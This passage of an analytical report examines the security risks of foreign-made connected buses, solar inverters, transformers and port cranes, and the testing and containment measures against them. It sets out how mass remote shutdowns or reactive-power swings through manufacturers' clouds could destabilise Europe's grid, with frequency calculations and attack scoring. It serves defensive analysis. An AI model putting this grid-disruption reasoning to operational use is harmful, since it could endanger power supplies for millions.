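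A year later Movia released an assessment by the consulting firm EY, which found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others. Yutong's answers and documents fully met EY's criteria for software updates. But EY relied on questionnaires and paperwork and did not test a bus. A manufacturer that planned to misuse its access would presumably give equally good answers, so the assessment is better evidence of good procedures than of what a bus can do. Movia seems to have recognised that good procedures were not enough, and said it would seek clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and incident reports. Hemmer-Hansen (2026), in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*, linked Movia's plans for tighter security to the Norwegian test.

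The British inquiry took longer than some accounts suggest. RSIS reports that it ended on 3 January 2026 and reached the same conclusion as Ruter, that remote deactivation was technically possible. According to Westminster Brief, however, a minister told the House of Lords five days later that the government was still looking into the Norwegian reports. In March another minister declined to release any findings before the House of Commons Transport Committee had received them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Buses* (2026).

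Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises the letter that the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, finally sent the committee on 22 May. Yutong had made just over 600 of England's roughly 30,000 buses, or about 2%. Alexander considered the risk managed, partly because technicians update these buses in a workshop rather than remotely. Britain had also adopted two UN regulations that require vehicle manufacturers to manage cybersecurity and software updates.

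Installing updates in a workshop closes the route that worried Ruter most, if operators keep to that practice. The buses could still have a live mobile connection for diagnostics, and the summary does not indicate whether officials tested a bus to see what such a connection could reach.

Singapore's transport authority likewise reported that its 20 Yutong buses could not receive remote updates. Remote access to Yutong buses can therefore differ from one country to another. It seems to depend on the model and on what the customer orders, so a buyer may be able to order the buses without it.

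Norway's government is also considering limits based on the country of manufacture. Without new measures, by 2033 about 60% of Norwegian buses could come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation, according to *Regjeringen vurderer maksgrense for kinesiske busser* (Solberg, 2026). In August 2026 the transport ministry proposed guidance for public buyers and a security exemption from the rule that new buses must be emission-free. The minister, Jon-Ivar Nygård, said the country would need buses for civilian and military purposes in a crisis (Tu.no, *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet*, 2026). The consultation closed on 19 November.

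Such limits depend on deciding which buses count as Chinese. Volvo's Norwegian bus company says its vehicles have little Chinese content, but Solberg (2026), in *Avviser at europeiske busser er sterkt avhengige av kinesiske komponenter*, notes that this calculation leaves out the batteries. Movia classes its 49 Ebusco buses as European because the company is Dutch, although Ebusco assembles them in China, mostly from Chinese parts. RSIS counts 469 Chinese-made buses in Denmark, which equals Movia's 420 plus the 49 from Ebusco.

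Movia needs to establish who can send commands to a bus and who writes its software, whatever the bus's label. It needs to do this before the operators buy the bus, because it cannot make them replace buses during a contract, and some of its contracts could run until 2041.

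## Inverters, batteries and transformers on the power grid

An electricity grid stores very little energy, so supply has to match demand from second to second. The concern is that a manufacturer, or someone using its access, could upset that balance by switching off many inverters at once.

### How an inverter works

Direct current flows one way, while the voltage of Europe's alternating current swings from positive to negative and back 50 times a second. An inverter converts the one into the other with electronic switches that flip thousands of times a second. Suppose the panels supply 400 volts and the grid needs 200 volts at a given instant. The switches connect the 400 volts forwards for 75% of a very short interval and backwards for the other 25%:

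0.75 × 400 − 0.25 × 400 = 200 volts

By changing these percentages continuously, the inverter's processor traces out the wave the grid needs, and a filter smooths it.

The processor also holds a set of limits called the grid profile. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the Norwegian consultancy DNV wrote for the industry association SolarPower Europe, describes the limits in European standards. An inverter must disconnect if the grid's frequency leaves the range from 47.5 to 51.5 hertz, or if the voltage stays below 85% or above 110% of normal for too long. Technicians can change these settings on site or remotely.

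A battery's inverter can both supply power to the grid and draw power from it, so a hostile command could upset the balance of supply and demand twice as much as switching the battery off would. Switching off a battery that is supplying 5 kilowatts removes 5 kilowatts from the grid, but ordering it to charge at 5 kilowatts creates a shortfall of 10 kilowatts.

### What the maker's cloud can do

A home inverter usually connects to the internet through the household's router or a SIM card in the inverter. It uploads readings to the manufacturer's cloud, where the owner and the installer can see them. Other companies may also need access, such as aggregators, which run thousands of small systems together as if they were one power station. They generally connect through the manufacturer's interface, so the manufacturer decides what each can do. The manufacturer typically has the most access.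 It can read the data, change settings, replace firmware and send control commands, including one to stop the inverter.

DNV found that manufacturers usually lose direct access to a large solar farm once it enters service, because the operator sends commands through its own control system. Manufacturers still supply the firmware and often help with faults. Rooftop systems, which are less protected, made up about 65% of Europe's solar capacity in 2024.

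Few owners disconnect their inverters from the internet. DNV assumed that 70% of home and small-business systems were online but thought the real figure was above 90%, partly because some manufacturers limit the warranty on offline inverters. Households and small businesses have no security staff, and many installers know little about security. In its own inspections, DNV found that default passwords were very common in solar plants of every size.

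### Who makes the inverters

*Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity*, an International Energy Agency (IEA) commentary by Levi, Paoli and colleagues, describes inverters as control points, which is why their origin gets more attention than that of the panels. The IEA's best-known market figures cover other parts of the industry. In March 2026, it estimated that China had about 85% of production capacity in the solar supply chain and 80% in lithium-ion batteries, according to pv magazine Australia's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026).

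DNV calculated that 78% of the solar inverters shipped worldwide in 2023 came from China, while the EU's security research institute, EUISS, attributes about 55% of world shipments to Chinese companies. The figures may differ because some foreign brands manufacture in China. *US ban on Chinese inverters would harm local power industry, firms warn* (Xu, 2026) reports that Huawei and Sungrow are the two largest suppliers and that six of the top ten are Chinese. In Europe, Chinese companies supplied almost 80% of new inverters, according to the European Solar Manufacturing Council, which represents their European competitors (cited in PV Tech's *Solar inverter market to shrink in 2025-26 amid uncertainty*).

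The number of inverters already on roofs matters more for security than the share of new sales. DNV had no direct record of installed inverters, so it added up shipments to Europe from 2015 to 2023, a total of about 350 gigawatts (GW). It then assumed that each manufacturer could reach 70% of the capacity it had shipped. The table shows the results for the seven largest manufacturers.

| Manufacturer | Home country | Shipped to Europe, 2015–2023 (GW) | Within reach at 70% (GW) |
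|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | 114 | 80 |
| Sungrow | China | 54 | 38 |
| SMA | Germany | 30 | 21 |
| SolarEdge | Israel | 25 | 18 |
| GoodWe | China | 17 | 12 |
| Fronius | Austria | 17 | 12 |
| Growatt | China | 13 | 9 |

Six of these companies could reach more than 10 GW, and three of the six are not Chinese. DNV counted seven, but its own shipment figures give six. All of the numbers are probably too high. Europe had about 337 GW of solar panels installed at the end of 2024, so some of the inverters must have been replacements or still in warehouses. The 70% also includes large solar farms, where manufacturers usually lack direct access. But even if Huawei's figure is ten times too high, the company could still reach 8 GW.

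Christoph Podewils, the manufacturing council's secretary general, compared the more than 200 GW of European solar capacity that uses Chinese-made inverters to over 200 nuclear power plants, according to PV Tech's *ESMC calls for restriction of remote access to PV inverters from China*. The comparison holds only at full output. Solar panels produce nothing at night and very little on a dark winter afternoon, when Europe most needs electricity, so an attacker would have to act while the sun was shining to cut off much power.

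### The arithmetic of a mass shutdown

A grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. The turbines and generators in conventional power stations have heavy rotors that all turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency. If some supply disappears, the rotors' kinetic energy makes up the difference, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

The stored energy is H × S. Here S is the combined rating of the rotating generators, and H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could replace their full output. Energy of motion depends on the square of speed, so a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of it. If the rotors have to supply the missing power, ΔP, the frequency f₀ starts to fall at this rate:

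rate of fall = f₀ × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

Continental Europe plans for a sudden loss of 3 GW, roughly the output of its two largest nuclear reactors. That is also the output of 300,000 home solar systems of 10 kilowatts each in full sun. Taking f₀ as 50 hertz, H as 4 seconds and S as 300 GW:

50 × 3 ÷ (2 × 4 × 300) ≈ 0.06 hertz per second

When the grid's frequency falls to 49 hertz, automatic equipment starts disconnecting blocks of customers to protect the rest of the grid, a step called load shedding. The last column of the table shows how soon this would start if nothing slowed the fall.

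| Sudden loss | Home systems of 10 kW | Initial fall (hertz per second) | Time to reach 49 hertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GW | 300,000 | 0.06 | 16 seconds |
| 10 GW | 1 million | 0.2 | 5 seconds |
| 30 GW | 3 million | 0.6 | 1.6 seconds |

The grid has time to respond to a 3 GW loss. Grid operators pay power stations and batteries to stand by, and these start to react within seconds and must deliver their full reserve within 30 seconds. When two French nuclear units tripped together in 2023, removing 2.66 GW of supply, the frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz, and grid operators did not need to disconnect any customers.

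A 30 GW loss would overwhelm those reserves, and load shedding would have to cover most of the shortfall. European planners treat load shedding as reliable only when the grid's frequency falls no faster than about 1 hertz per second. At 0.6 hertz per second the grid might survive, but only by cutting off power to tens of millions of people.

The formula gives only the initial rate at which the frequency falls and leaves out the reserves. It also treats the continent as a single rotor, but a loss concentrated in one region can overload the lines into it and split the grid. S varies too. On a sunny spring day with low demand, few conventional power stations are running, so S might be half as large and the frequency would fall twice as fast. Solar inverters also produce the most power at such times.

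### How much would be too much

According to the American company Forescout, losing 4.5 GW of generation would be enough to lower the frequency of Europe's grid to 49 hertz. Forescout took the figure from earlier research and noted that it was less than 2% of Europe's solar capacity. A simple calculation gives the same result. Reserves cover the first 3 GW of the loss, which leaves a shortfall of 1.5 GW. Demand falls as the frequency drops, because some motors slow down. If total demand is only 150 GW and falls by 1%, or 1.5 GW, per hertz, a drop of one hertz makes up the shortfall.

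The 4.5 GW figure is a cautious estimate for a time when demand is low, and the grid has withstood a larger shortfall. On 8 January 2021 a fault in Croatia split the continental grid in two, leaving the western part about 6 GW short. The frequency there fell to about 49.74 hertz. French and Italian factories that had agreed to be disconnected in such an emergency were cut off automatically, which reduced demand by about 1.7 GW. The 4.5 GW figure is reasonable for planning, but losing that much would not black out Europe on most days.

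DNV's conclusions are unclear. It warned in its summary for SolarPower Europe that an attack on 3 GW could have significant implications for the grid, but in the chapter on its simulations it described the European grid as "quite resilient" to sudden losses of generation, citing the French case. It chose 10 GW as the loss most likely to set off a chain of failures, though it noted that a precise threshold would need further research. The detailed scenarios and results are confidential, so outsiders cannot check which description fits them better.

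DNV's simulations also showed a possible danger that the frequency formula does not cover. Besides useful power, inverters can supply or absorb reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Supplying it raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. If someone ordered a large number of inverters to switch rapidly between the two, the voltage could swing enough to make nearby power stations disconnect to avoid damage, even if every inverter stayed on. DNV could not determine how well existing controls would handle this.

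### Stolen accounts and willing manufacturers

DNV scored each way of attacking Europe's inverters from 1 to 5 for impact, ease and likelihood, and multiplied the three numbers. Breaking into a manufacturer and using its access scored 36, as did exploiting a flaw in the login system. An attack with the manufacturer's help scored 25. Its impact and ease were both 5, because DNV considered such an attack trivial for a company with full access, but its likelihood was 1, a score defined to include events that could count as a declaration of war.

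DNV rated all of these as high risks and advised against reading much into differences within a level, which is sensible because multiplying rough judgements can make them look more exact than they are. If relations with China worsened and DNV raised the likelihood of a manufacturer helping from 1 to 2, the score would double to 50, in the top "critical" band and higher than any other score in the study. The ranking therefore applies to peacetime. It is a good reason for a European government to worry about stolen passwords first, but not to stop worrying about who owns the manufacturer.

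As DNV explained, testers would miss harmful code unless they happened to trigger it. They could read all of the source code instead, but the manufacturer would have to hand over its trade secrets, and they would have to repeat the review after every update.

### Flaws in Chinese and Western products

In March 2025 Forescout published research on six of the world's ten largest solar equipment suppliers: Huawei, Sungrow, Ginlong Solis, Growatt and GoodWe from China, and SMA from Germany. It found 46 new vulnerabilities in products from Sungrow, Growatt and SMA, most of them in Growatt's and only one in SMA's. Some would have let an attacker take control of a whole fleet of inverters. The companies have since fixed the vulnerabilities.

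These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the brands, because researchers find more flaws where they look harder or where a company exposes more of its system to the internet. They found none in Huawei's products but may have missed some. Forescout also catalogued 93 vulnerabilities in solar equipment that others had already reported. Of these, 38% affected monitoring devices, 25% affected cloud services and only 15% directly affected inverters. Replacing a Chinese inverter may therefore leave the weakest part of the system in place.

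Some cloud services manage solar equipment from many brands. Solarman, a Chinese platform, has access to roughly 200 GW of solar capacity worldwide, according to DNV. That is more than any single manufacturer has shipped to Europe. The security company Bitdefender found flaws in the platform that let an attacker take over any account.

Langerová, interviewed for PV Tech's *Is Europe ready to tackle solar cybersecurity risks*, considers these cloud connections the main risk and points out that Russia is more aggressive towards Europe than China is. She has a good case, because a Russian group that broke into a Chinese manufacturer's cloud could use the same commands as the manufacturer and cause the same blackout. According to the same article, China does not allow remote control of devices on its own power grid.

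pv magazine's *The real cybersecurity debate around Chinese inverters is only just beginning* (2026) makes a related objection to replacing inverters by nationality. Some Western manufacturers have factories or partners in China, and a solar plant contains cameras, weather sensors and data recorders that also connect to networks. These are good reasons to check the whole plant. They are weaker reasons to leave the inverter alone, since a weather sensor cannot usually switch off the power.

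Real attacks on solar equipment have so far been minor. DNV listed four up to October 2024. In one, intruders added about 800 monitoring devices to a network of hijacked machines that helped hide bank thefts. In another, a pro-Russian group published passwords for 22 customers' sites in Lithuania but did not use them to disrupt anything. In a third, solar panel owners in Romania used installers' passwords to disable a voltage protection so they could sell more electricity.

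### The undocumented communication devices

On 14 May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take apart grid-connected equipment to check its security had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. Reuters attributed the story, which TechCentral republished, to two unnamed people. One of them said that over the previous nine months experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

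Such a radio could bypass a utility's firewall. One source called the devices "a built-in way to physically destroy the grid", but nothing else in the article supports so strong a claim. The sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. Finding radios in ten of 20 inverters would be a very different problem from finding them in ten of 20,000. The security specialist Bruce Schneier called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" (Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*).

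The links could plausibly have a harmless purpose, although, as with the crane modems, that would not make them safe. A few weeks before the Reuters story, DNV wrote that manufacturers commonly add cellular links to industrial devices to make support more reliable, and often document them poorly. DNV had looked for backdoors in solar inverters and found no direct evidence of a deliberate one. The US energy department told Reuters that such functions "may not have malicious intent" but that buyers needed to know about them.

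Official confirmation since then has been partial. In August 2025 the US Federal Highway Administration circulated a security note about solar-powered roadside equipment such as chargers, weather stations and traffic cameras. The note said undocumented cellular radios had been found "in certain foreign-manufactured power inverters" and in battery management systems, the electronics that control charging, as TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025) reports. It did not name the country the products came from, according to Slashdot's *US Warns Hidden Radios May Be Embedded In Solar-Powered Highway Infrastructure*, so it supports the claim that such radios exist but not that China put them there.

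The US Federal Railroad Administration's *Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (2026), issued in January, advises railways to treat inverters and battery management systems as networked operational technology and to remove communication devices they don't use. The alert cites the Reuters article, so it isn't independent confirmation.

By the summer of 2026, the American government's public argument rested on what inverters' ordinary, documented connections make possible, and no longer depended on hidden radios. When the US communications regulator, the FCC, added foreign-made inverters to its list of equipment it considers a security risk, it quoted officials on what the inverters' remote connections "could enable", such as switching them off or copying data (FCC, 2026). A second decision in August extended the same reasoning to inverters with wired connections, according to Mayer Brown (2026).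 No government has published a photograph, model number or technical description of any of the hidden radios.

### The Deye shutdowns

In mid-November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States, Britain and Pakistan. A message on the screens told owners that they could not use the inverter in their country and should contact the supplier. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many stopped, and no grid operator reported a disturbance.

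The most likely explanation is a dispute over sales territories. Sol-Ark, an American company, sells Deye-made inverters under its own name and had exclusive rights to that market. The inverters that stopped were cheaper, Deye-branded units that buyers had imported through other sellers. Disabling them would protect Sol-Ark's sales and show other distributors that Deye kept its agreements.

Deye said instead that the affected models lacked the safety certification needed in the United States, and that a check built into each inverter had produced the message automatically, without a command from China. The two explanations could both be partly true, since a manufacturer might use the same check to enforce safety rules and sales contracts. But safety alone doesn't easily explain why inverters that had been running without trouble stopped at about the same time, or why inverters in Britain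 and Pakistan stopped too. There is no evidence that the shutdown was a political test, as some commentators suspected, and a government that wanted to keep such a power secret would be unlikely to display a message on customers' screens.

It is unclear whether inverters that had never been online also stopped. If they did, Deye would be right that the check is built in, and disconnecting an inverter would not protect its owner. If only connected inverters stopped, the shutdown probably involved Deye's servers.

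Either way, the shutdowns are the best public evidence that a Chinese manufacturer can disable inverters in customers' homes abroad, and has done so. They resemble the shutdowns of Newag trains in Poland, where the apparent motive was also commercial. Neither case shows that a manufacturer would do the same on a government's orders, but both weaken the argument that no company would risk its reputation by shutting down its customers' equipment.

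### The transformer sent to Sandia

A transformer changes the voltage of an alternating current. Two coils of wire share an iron core, and the ratio of their turns sets the ratio of the voltages, so an input coil of 1,000 turns and an output coil of 100 turns reduce 230,000 volts to 23,000. This takes no software, but large transformers have electronics that monitor temperature, run the cooling fans and pumps, and operate the tap changer, which adjusts the voltage slightly by changing the number of turns in use.

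In the summer of 2019, a transformer weighing more than 200 tonnes, made by the Chinese company JiangSu HuaPeng, arrived at the port of Houston. The Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity from government dams, had ordered it for a substation near Denver. The government instead sent it under escort to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which works on nuclear weapons and studies the security of power equipment. The Wall Street Journal revealed this in May 2020.

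On 1 May 2020, a few weeks before the Journal's story, President Trump issued Executive Order 13920. It declared foreign equipment on the high-voltage grid a national emergency and allowed the energy secretary to block purchases linked to foreign adversaries. That December, the energy department used the order to ban certain Chinese equipment for utilities that supply important military sites. President Biden suspended the order on his first day in office, and the department revoked the ban in April 2021.

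Many people assumed that the order resulted from something Sandia had found. In 2021 Latham Saddler, a former National Security Council official, said examiners had found hardware that would let someone in China switch the transformer off. He offered no proof, and the energy department has never confirmed his claim. Sandia's findings remain unpublished. The manufacturer denied wrongdoing.

Saddler's account is possible, but it doesn't explain how a hidden device could switch off a transformer from China. Circuit breakers elsewhere in the substation connect and disconnect a transformer, which has no off switch of its own. The device could perhaps report a false fault that made the breakers open, or stop the cooling so that the transformer overheated. It would also need a radio or a connection to the substation's network to receive a command from China. A short technical description could show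 whether the device had these features without revealing much about how Sandia works.

The government may have stayed silent because it found something and didn't want to show China what it can detect, or because it found nothing and didn't want to admit taking apart a transformer worth millions of dollars. After more than six years, the case provides good evidence that the government was worried, but very little about what was in the transformer. If it contained something harmful, American utilities that own similar transformers still don't have the information they need to check them.

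### The attack on Polish wind and solar sites

The most serious known attack on renewable power plants took place in Poland on 29 December 2025, and it did not involve an equipment manufacturer's access. In freezing weather, intruders attacked more than 30 wind and solar sites, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, described the attack in a report the following month.

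The intruders got into the wind and solar sites through Fortinet firewalls that also provided remote access. The firewalls required only a password to log in, and some had known flaws. The intruders then found control equipment that still had default passwords. They loaded damaged firmware onto some of the controllers that connect each site to the grid operator, so that the controllers could not restart, and deleted files on others. The equipment came from Hitachi Energy, the Polish company Mikronika and the Taiwanese company Moxa, among others.

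Grid operators could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating, so the harm was much smaller than if the sites had stopped producing power. The same thing had happened in Germany in 2022 and 2023, when attacks forced the turbine maker Nordex and a large maintenance company to cut their remote connections to wind farms. The attack on the heating plant failed because security software blocked the program meant to erase the plant's computers.

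CERT Polska thought the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation, but concluded that losing all the sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time. It linked the attack to a group that Western governments associate with Russia's domestic security service, the FSB. The security company ESET instead suspected Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. Neither suggested that a Chinese supplier had helped.

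Solar farms are vulnerable even to attackers who have no help from a manufacturer. In the Polish attack, a hostile state used ordinary network-intrusion skills to permanently damage control equipment at dozens of sites in one day. But the intruders had to enter many separately run sites, and still reached too little capacity to endanger the grid. A manufacturer could reach far more with one command through its cloud. Deye's shutdowns showed that a manufacturer can disable equipment this way, but no hostile state is known to have used a manufacturer's access to attack a grid.

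### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity shortly after 12:30 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the day before SolarPower Europe published DNV's study. Trains stopped, mobile networks failed and people were trapped in lifts. Grid operators restored Portugal's transmission network around midnight and Spain's at about 4 a.m. the next day. The Spanish government looked for signs of a cyberattack on the grid operator and power companies and found none.

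Rising voltage caused the blackout. An expert panel from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that the voltage in Spain had been unsteady that morning and rose rapidly just before the collapse. High voltage made some generators disconnect to protect themselves. Many of them had been absorbing reactive power, so their loss raised the voltage further and made others disconnect. Spain lost about 2.5 GW of generation in roughly the first 20 seconds. Its grid then lost synchronism with France's, the lines between them disconnected, and the whole peninsula lost power less than half a minute after the first large loss of generation.

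The first losses were smaller than the 3 GW loss that continental Europe plans for. Load shedding worked as designed, but it is meant to correct a shortage of power. Cutting off customers probably made the overvoltage worse, because lightly loaded lines tend to run at higher voltage. No human operator could have diagnosed the problem and responded in time.

Inverter settings were part of the cause. Under the Spanish rules of the time, most wind and solar plants kept a fixed ratio between useful and reactive power, regardless of the voltage. When they reduced their output quickly, they also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. Several conventional power stations also failed to control the voltage as much as the grid operator expected, so solar power alone was not to blame.

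The blackout makes DNV's concern about voltage much more credible, but it doesn't show that anyone could cause another by remote command. The weakness depended on which power stations were running that day, and an attacker would need to know a lot about the state of the grid to find such a moment. Still, the number of gigawatts a manufacturer could switch off is only part of the danger. The same cloud service that can stop an inverter can often change how it responds to voltage, and the owner would see no difference in the electricity it produced.

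## Testing the equipment and limiting what it can do

Owners can check equipment for anything that should not be there and limit the harm it could do if they miss something. In engineering, assurance means evidence from inspection, testing or monitoring that equipment does what it should and nothing else. Containment means limiting the possible harm, on the assumption that this evidence will always be incomplete.

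### Inspecting the hardware

The best time to inspect a crane is between its delivery and its first connection to the port's network. The crane isn't in use yet, so inspectors can open its cabinets without holding up ships, though its start may be delayed by a few days. They can photograph the circuit boards, note every SIM card and serial number, and record a hash of each controller's program and firmware so that later inspectors can see what has changed. To catch changes made before delivery, the port also needs hashes directly from the companies that made the controllers and drives.

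Inspectors can look for undocumented radios with a spectrum analyser, which shows the radio signals in an area. If a hidden modem transmits for one minute a day at an unpredictable time, a two-hour survey has only about an 8% chance of catching it. Metal cabinets also weaken the signal. A search by hand can find a modem that isn't transmitting, but the searchers must be able to read electrical drawings and be willing to climb the crane. They may still miss a radio built into an ordinary-looking chip unless they X-ray the board or take a sample apart.

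A hardware bill of materials lists the parts in a machine and who made them. If an inspector finds a modem that isn't on the list, the inspector has grounds for a complaint without having to show what the modem was for. But the maker writes the list, so a dishonest maker can leave the modem out, and the port will find it only by opening the cabinet.

### Examining the software

A software bill of materials, which lists a product's software components, is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool for recording software activity that developers had built into thousands of products. Many owners spent weeks finding out whether they had it, but an owner with complete lists could have searched them in minutes. These lists go out of date with every software update, and they do not help owners find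 harmful code that the maker wrote itself.

Firmware analysts work from the file that the device runs. They unpack it, look for built-in passwords and hidden accounts, and translate the machine instructions into a form people can follow. The researchers in Poland found the locks in the Newag trains this way, but they knew which trains had stopped and roughly when. An analyst without such clues has to search the whole program for something that may not exist. The work can take weeks for each device, the maker may have encrypted the file, and the next update makes part of the analysis obsolete. AI tools like those that helped Forescout adapt an attack on a controller should also reduce the work this analysis takes.

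Penetration testers attack the equipment with its owner's permission. They are good at finding what a real intruder would try first, such as default passwords and services open to the internet, and most of the weaknesses that the US Coast Guard found on cranes were of this kind. They are unlikely to find a deliberate backdoor protected by a strong password. At 1,000 guesses a second, a tester would need about 100 billion years to try every password of 12 random letters and digits. Testing can also crash old controllers by sending them unexpected messages, so a port has to take the crane out of service first.

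Source code is much easier to read than machine instructions, so reviewers who have it can find careless mistakes and hidden conditions. But few buyers can persuade a manufacturer to share its code, and even fewer have the staff to review it.

### Britain's Huawei laboratory

The longest public record of such a review comes from a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 to examine the Chinese company's equipment for British telecoms networks. Huawei owned the centre, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed its work. As of 2020, Huawei was the only supplier with which the NCSC had agreed a special plan of this kind. Employees needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 an oversight board reported on the centre every year. The NCSC's chief executive chaired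 the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair.

In 2018 the centre's 38 employees completed 39 evaluations of single products and three evaluations of operators' wider installations, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*. They reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators that year. Many were basic, including default passwords, and some remained from earlier versions. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* describes a more serious flaw found in 2019, which Huawei fixed before anyone could exploit it.

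The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. That is evidence in Huawei's favour, since vetted specialists had spent years looking. But a deliberate flaw can look just like a careless one, and a spy with hundreds of careless flaws to exploit would not need to add any.

The centre's biggest difficulty was showing that the code its staff read was the code that British networks ran. To link the two, the centre had to run the source code through a compiler, the tool that translates it into machine instructions, and compare the resulting file (the binary) with the one in use:

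build(source code reviewed) = binary installed in the network?

If the two files match, the review applies to the installed equipment. If they differ, the cause may be harmless, because some compilers insert the date or process files in a varying order, or it may be a few altered instructions among millions. Reviewers can find out only by studying the binary, which is the slow work that reading the source was supposed to avoid. The SolarWinds intruders swapped a source file during the build, so their backdoor was in the compiled software but not in the company's stored source code.

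Huawei's builds were very hard to repeat. Its build computers contained leftovers from earlier jobs, some of its tools could produce different output from the same input, and the centre could not easily recreate many of the setups. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* records that Huawei's headquarters had been sending the reviewers only a selection from its files, and that every package contained more code when the company resent them in 2017. In a trial of four products, the centre could at first rebuild only one reliably, and no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with other software in their networks. From 2018 the board offered only "limited assurance" that Britain had managed the risks.

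A post on a cryptography mailing list, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, argued that it was unfair to hold only Huawei to this standard, because developers of operating systems and firmware seldom achieve repeatable builds. This is a good reason not to treat Huawei's failure as a sign of guilt. Reviewers of crane or scanner source code would probably run into the same problem, whoever made the equipment.

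By the end of 2020 Huawei had supplied eight software builds that the centre could link to their source code, and it had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported that year, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*. But the Oversight Board still saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of the company's software. Many circuit boards also used an operating system that was losing normal support, and a quarter of them still needed work at the end of 2020, more than two years after the problem came to light.

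American sanctions did more than any test result to end the centre's original role. After the United States tightened its restrictions on Huawei in May 2020, the NCSC doubted it could still vouch for some of the company's future products and advised operators to stop buying them. The British government decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks by 2027. The sanctions also covered the centre because it was part of Huawei, so the company moved it into a separate subsidiary in November 2020.

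The 2021 report was the last the government published. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the Telegraph, says that Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, decided to withhold the next one, and that work in Banbury was continuing. The government has since replaced the oversight committee with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. Outsiders therefore have no regular account of what the laboratory finds in the Huawei equipment that British networks still use.

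No single port could afford a laboratory like this. Several countries could share one for cranes or scanners, but the maker would have to be willing to hand over its code, fix its build process and wait for the results. Huawei had a reason to agree because it had a large British market to protect, but a crane builder that already has two years of orders might refuse.

### Containing what testing misses

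Network segmentation means dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the others. A port can put each crane behind its own firewall and allow only a short list of connections. Someone who takes over an office computer or another crane then has no direct path to the crane's motors. The port first has to work out which connections each crane needs, and a mistake can stop the crane. Firewalls have flaws too, as the attack on Polish wind and solar sites showed.

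A one-way data link is harder to defeat. It typically consists of an optical fibre with a transmitter at the crane's end and only a receiver at the other, so nobody can send a command back through it, even by using a stolen password or exploiting a software error. Ordinary network programs expect a reply to each message, so the port has to put a computer at each end to simulate the other side of the exchange. The link does not protect the data, because it carries whatever the crane's computers send. It also rules out remote repair and any service that has to send the crane instructions.

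Remote repair needs a separate connection that stays closed most of the time. The port opens it to a named person for a set period, through an intermediate computer that records everything the person does. If a crane needs 12 two-hour sessions a year, the connection is open for 24 hours, or about 0.3% of the year. An intruder who has stolen the supplier's password will usually find it closed. A malicious technician can still do harm during an approved session, unless someone is watching who understands the work well enough to intervene.

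Monitoring network traffic can reveal misuse that the other measures did not prevent. Software records which machines normally communicate and raises an alarm when it detects something new, such as a controller receiving a program at three in the morning. False alarms are the main drawback. If a crane's network carries a million messages a day and the software wrongly flags one in 100,000, staff will have ten alarms a day to investigate for that crane alone. The monitoring sensor also has to be on the crane's internal network.

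Local approval lets the port decide when to install an update. Its engineers can first try the new firmware on a spare drive with the clock set forward a year, which might expose a fault timed for a particular date. The test would not expose a fault triggered by some other condition, like the Newag locks that depended on a train's location.

A driver in the cabin cannot operate a crane manually if its controller has stopped, because the joystick works through the controller. Some protection works without software. Hoist brakes normally close by spring force when the power fails, and a wired emergency stop can cut that power. To keep handling containers, though, a port needs clean copies of the controller's program, spare controllers, staff who can install them, or another crane.

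### One crane, step by step

This example uses an imaginary crane built in China with European controls. It has an undocumented modem on its spreader and a permanent maintenance link to its builder. A technician has installed a remote-login program to avoid climbing the crane, and a cloud service receives the crane's diagnostic readings and can send it commands. Engineers visit with laptops, and the crane needs firmware updates and spare parts. The table shows the port adding one measure at a time.

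| Step | What changes | Routes still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find and remove the modem | Nobody can bypass the firewall through it | Maintenance link, technician's remote login, cloud service, laptops, updates, withheld spares |
| 2. Put the crane in its own network segment | The firewall blocks the remote-login program and office computers | Maintenance link, cloud service, laptops, updates, withheld spares |
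| 3. Send diagnostics through a one-way link | The cloud service can receive readings but not send commands | Maintenance link, laptops, updates, withheld spares |
| 4. Allow only supervised, timed sessions | The maintenance link is closed about 99.7% of the time | Approved sessions, laptops, updates, withheld spares |
| 5. Approve updates locally and check laptops | The maker cannot install firmware by itself; known malware is less likely to get in | Approved sessions, visiting engineers, harmful code that passes the trial, withheld spares |
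| 6. Monitor the crane's internal network | Staff may notice misuse sooner | The same as after step 5 |
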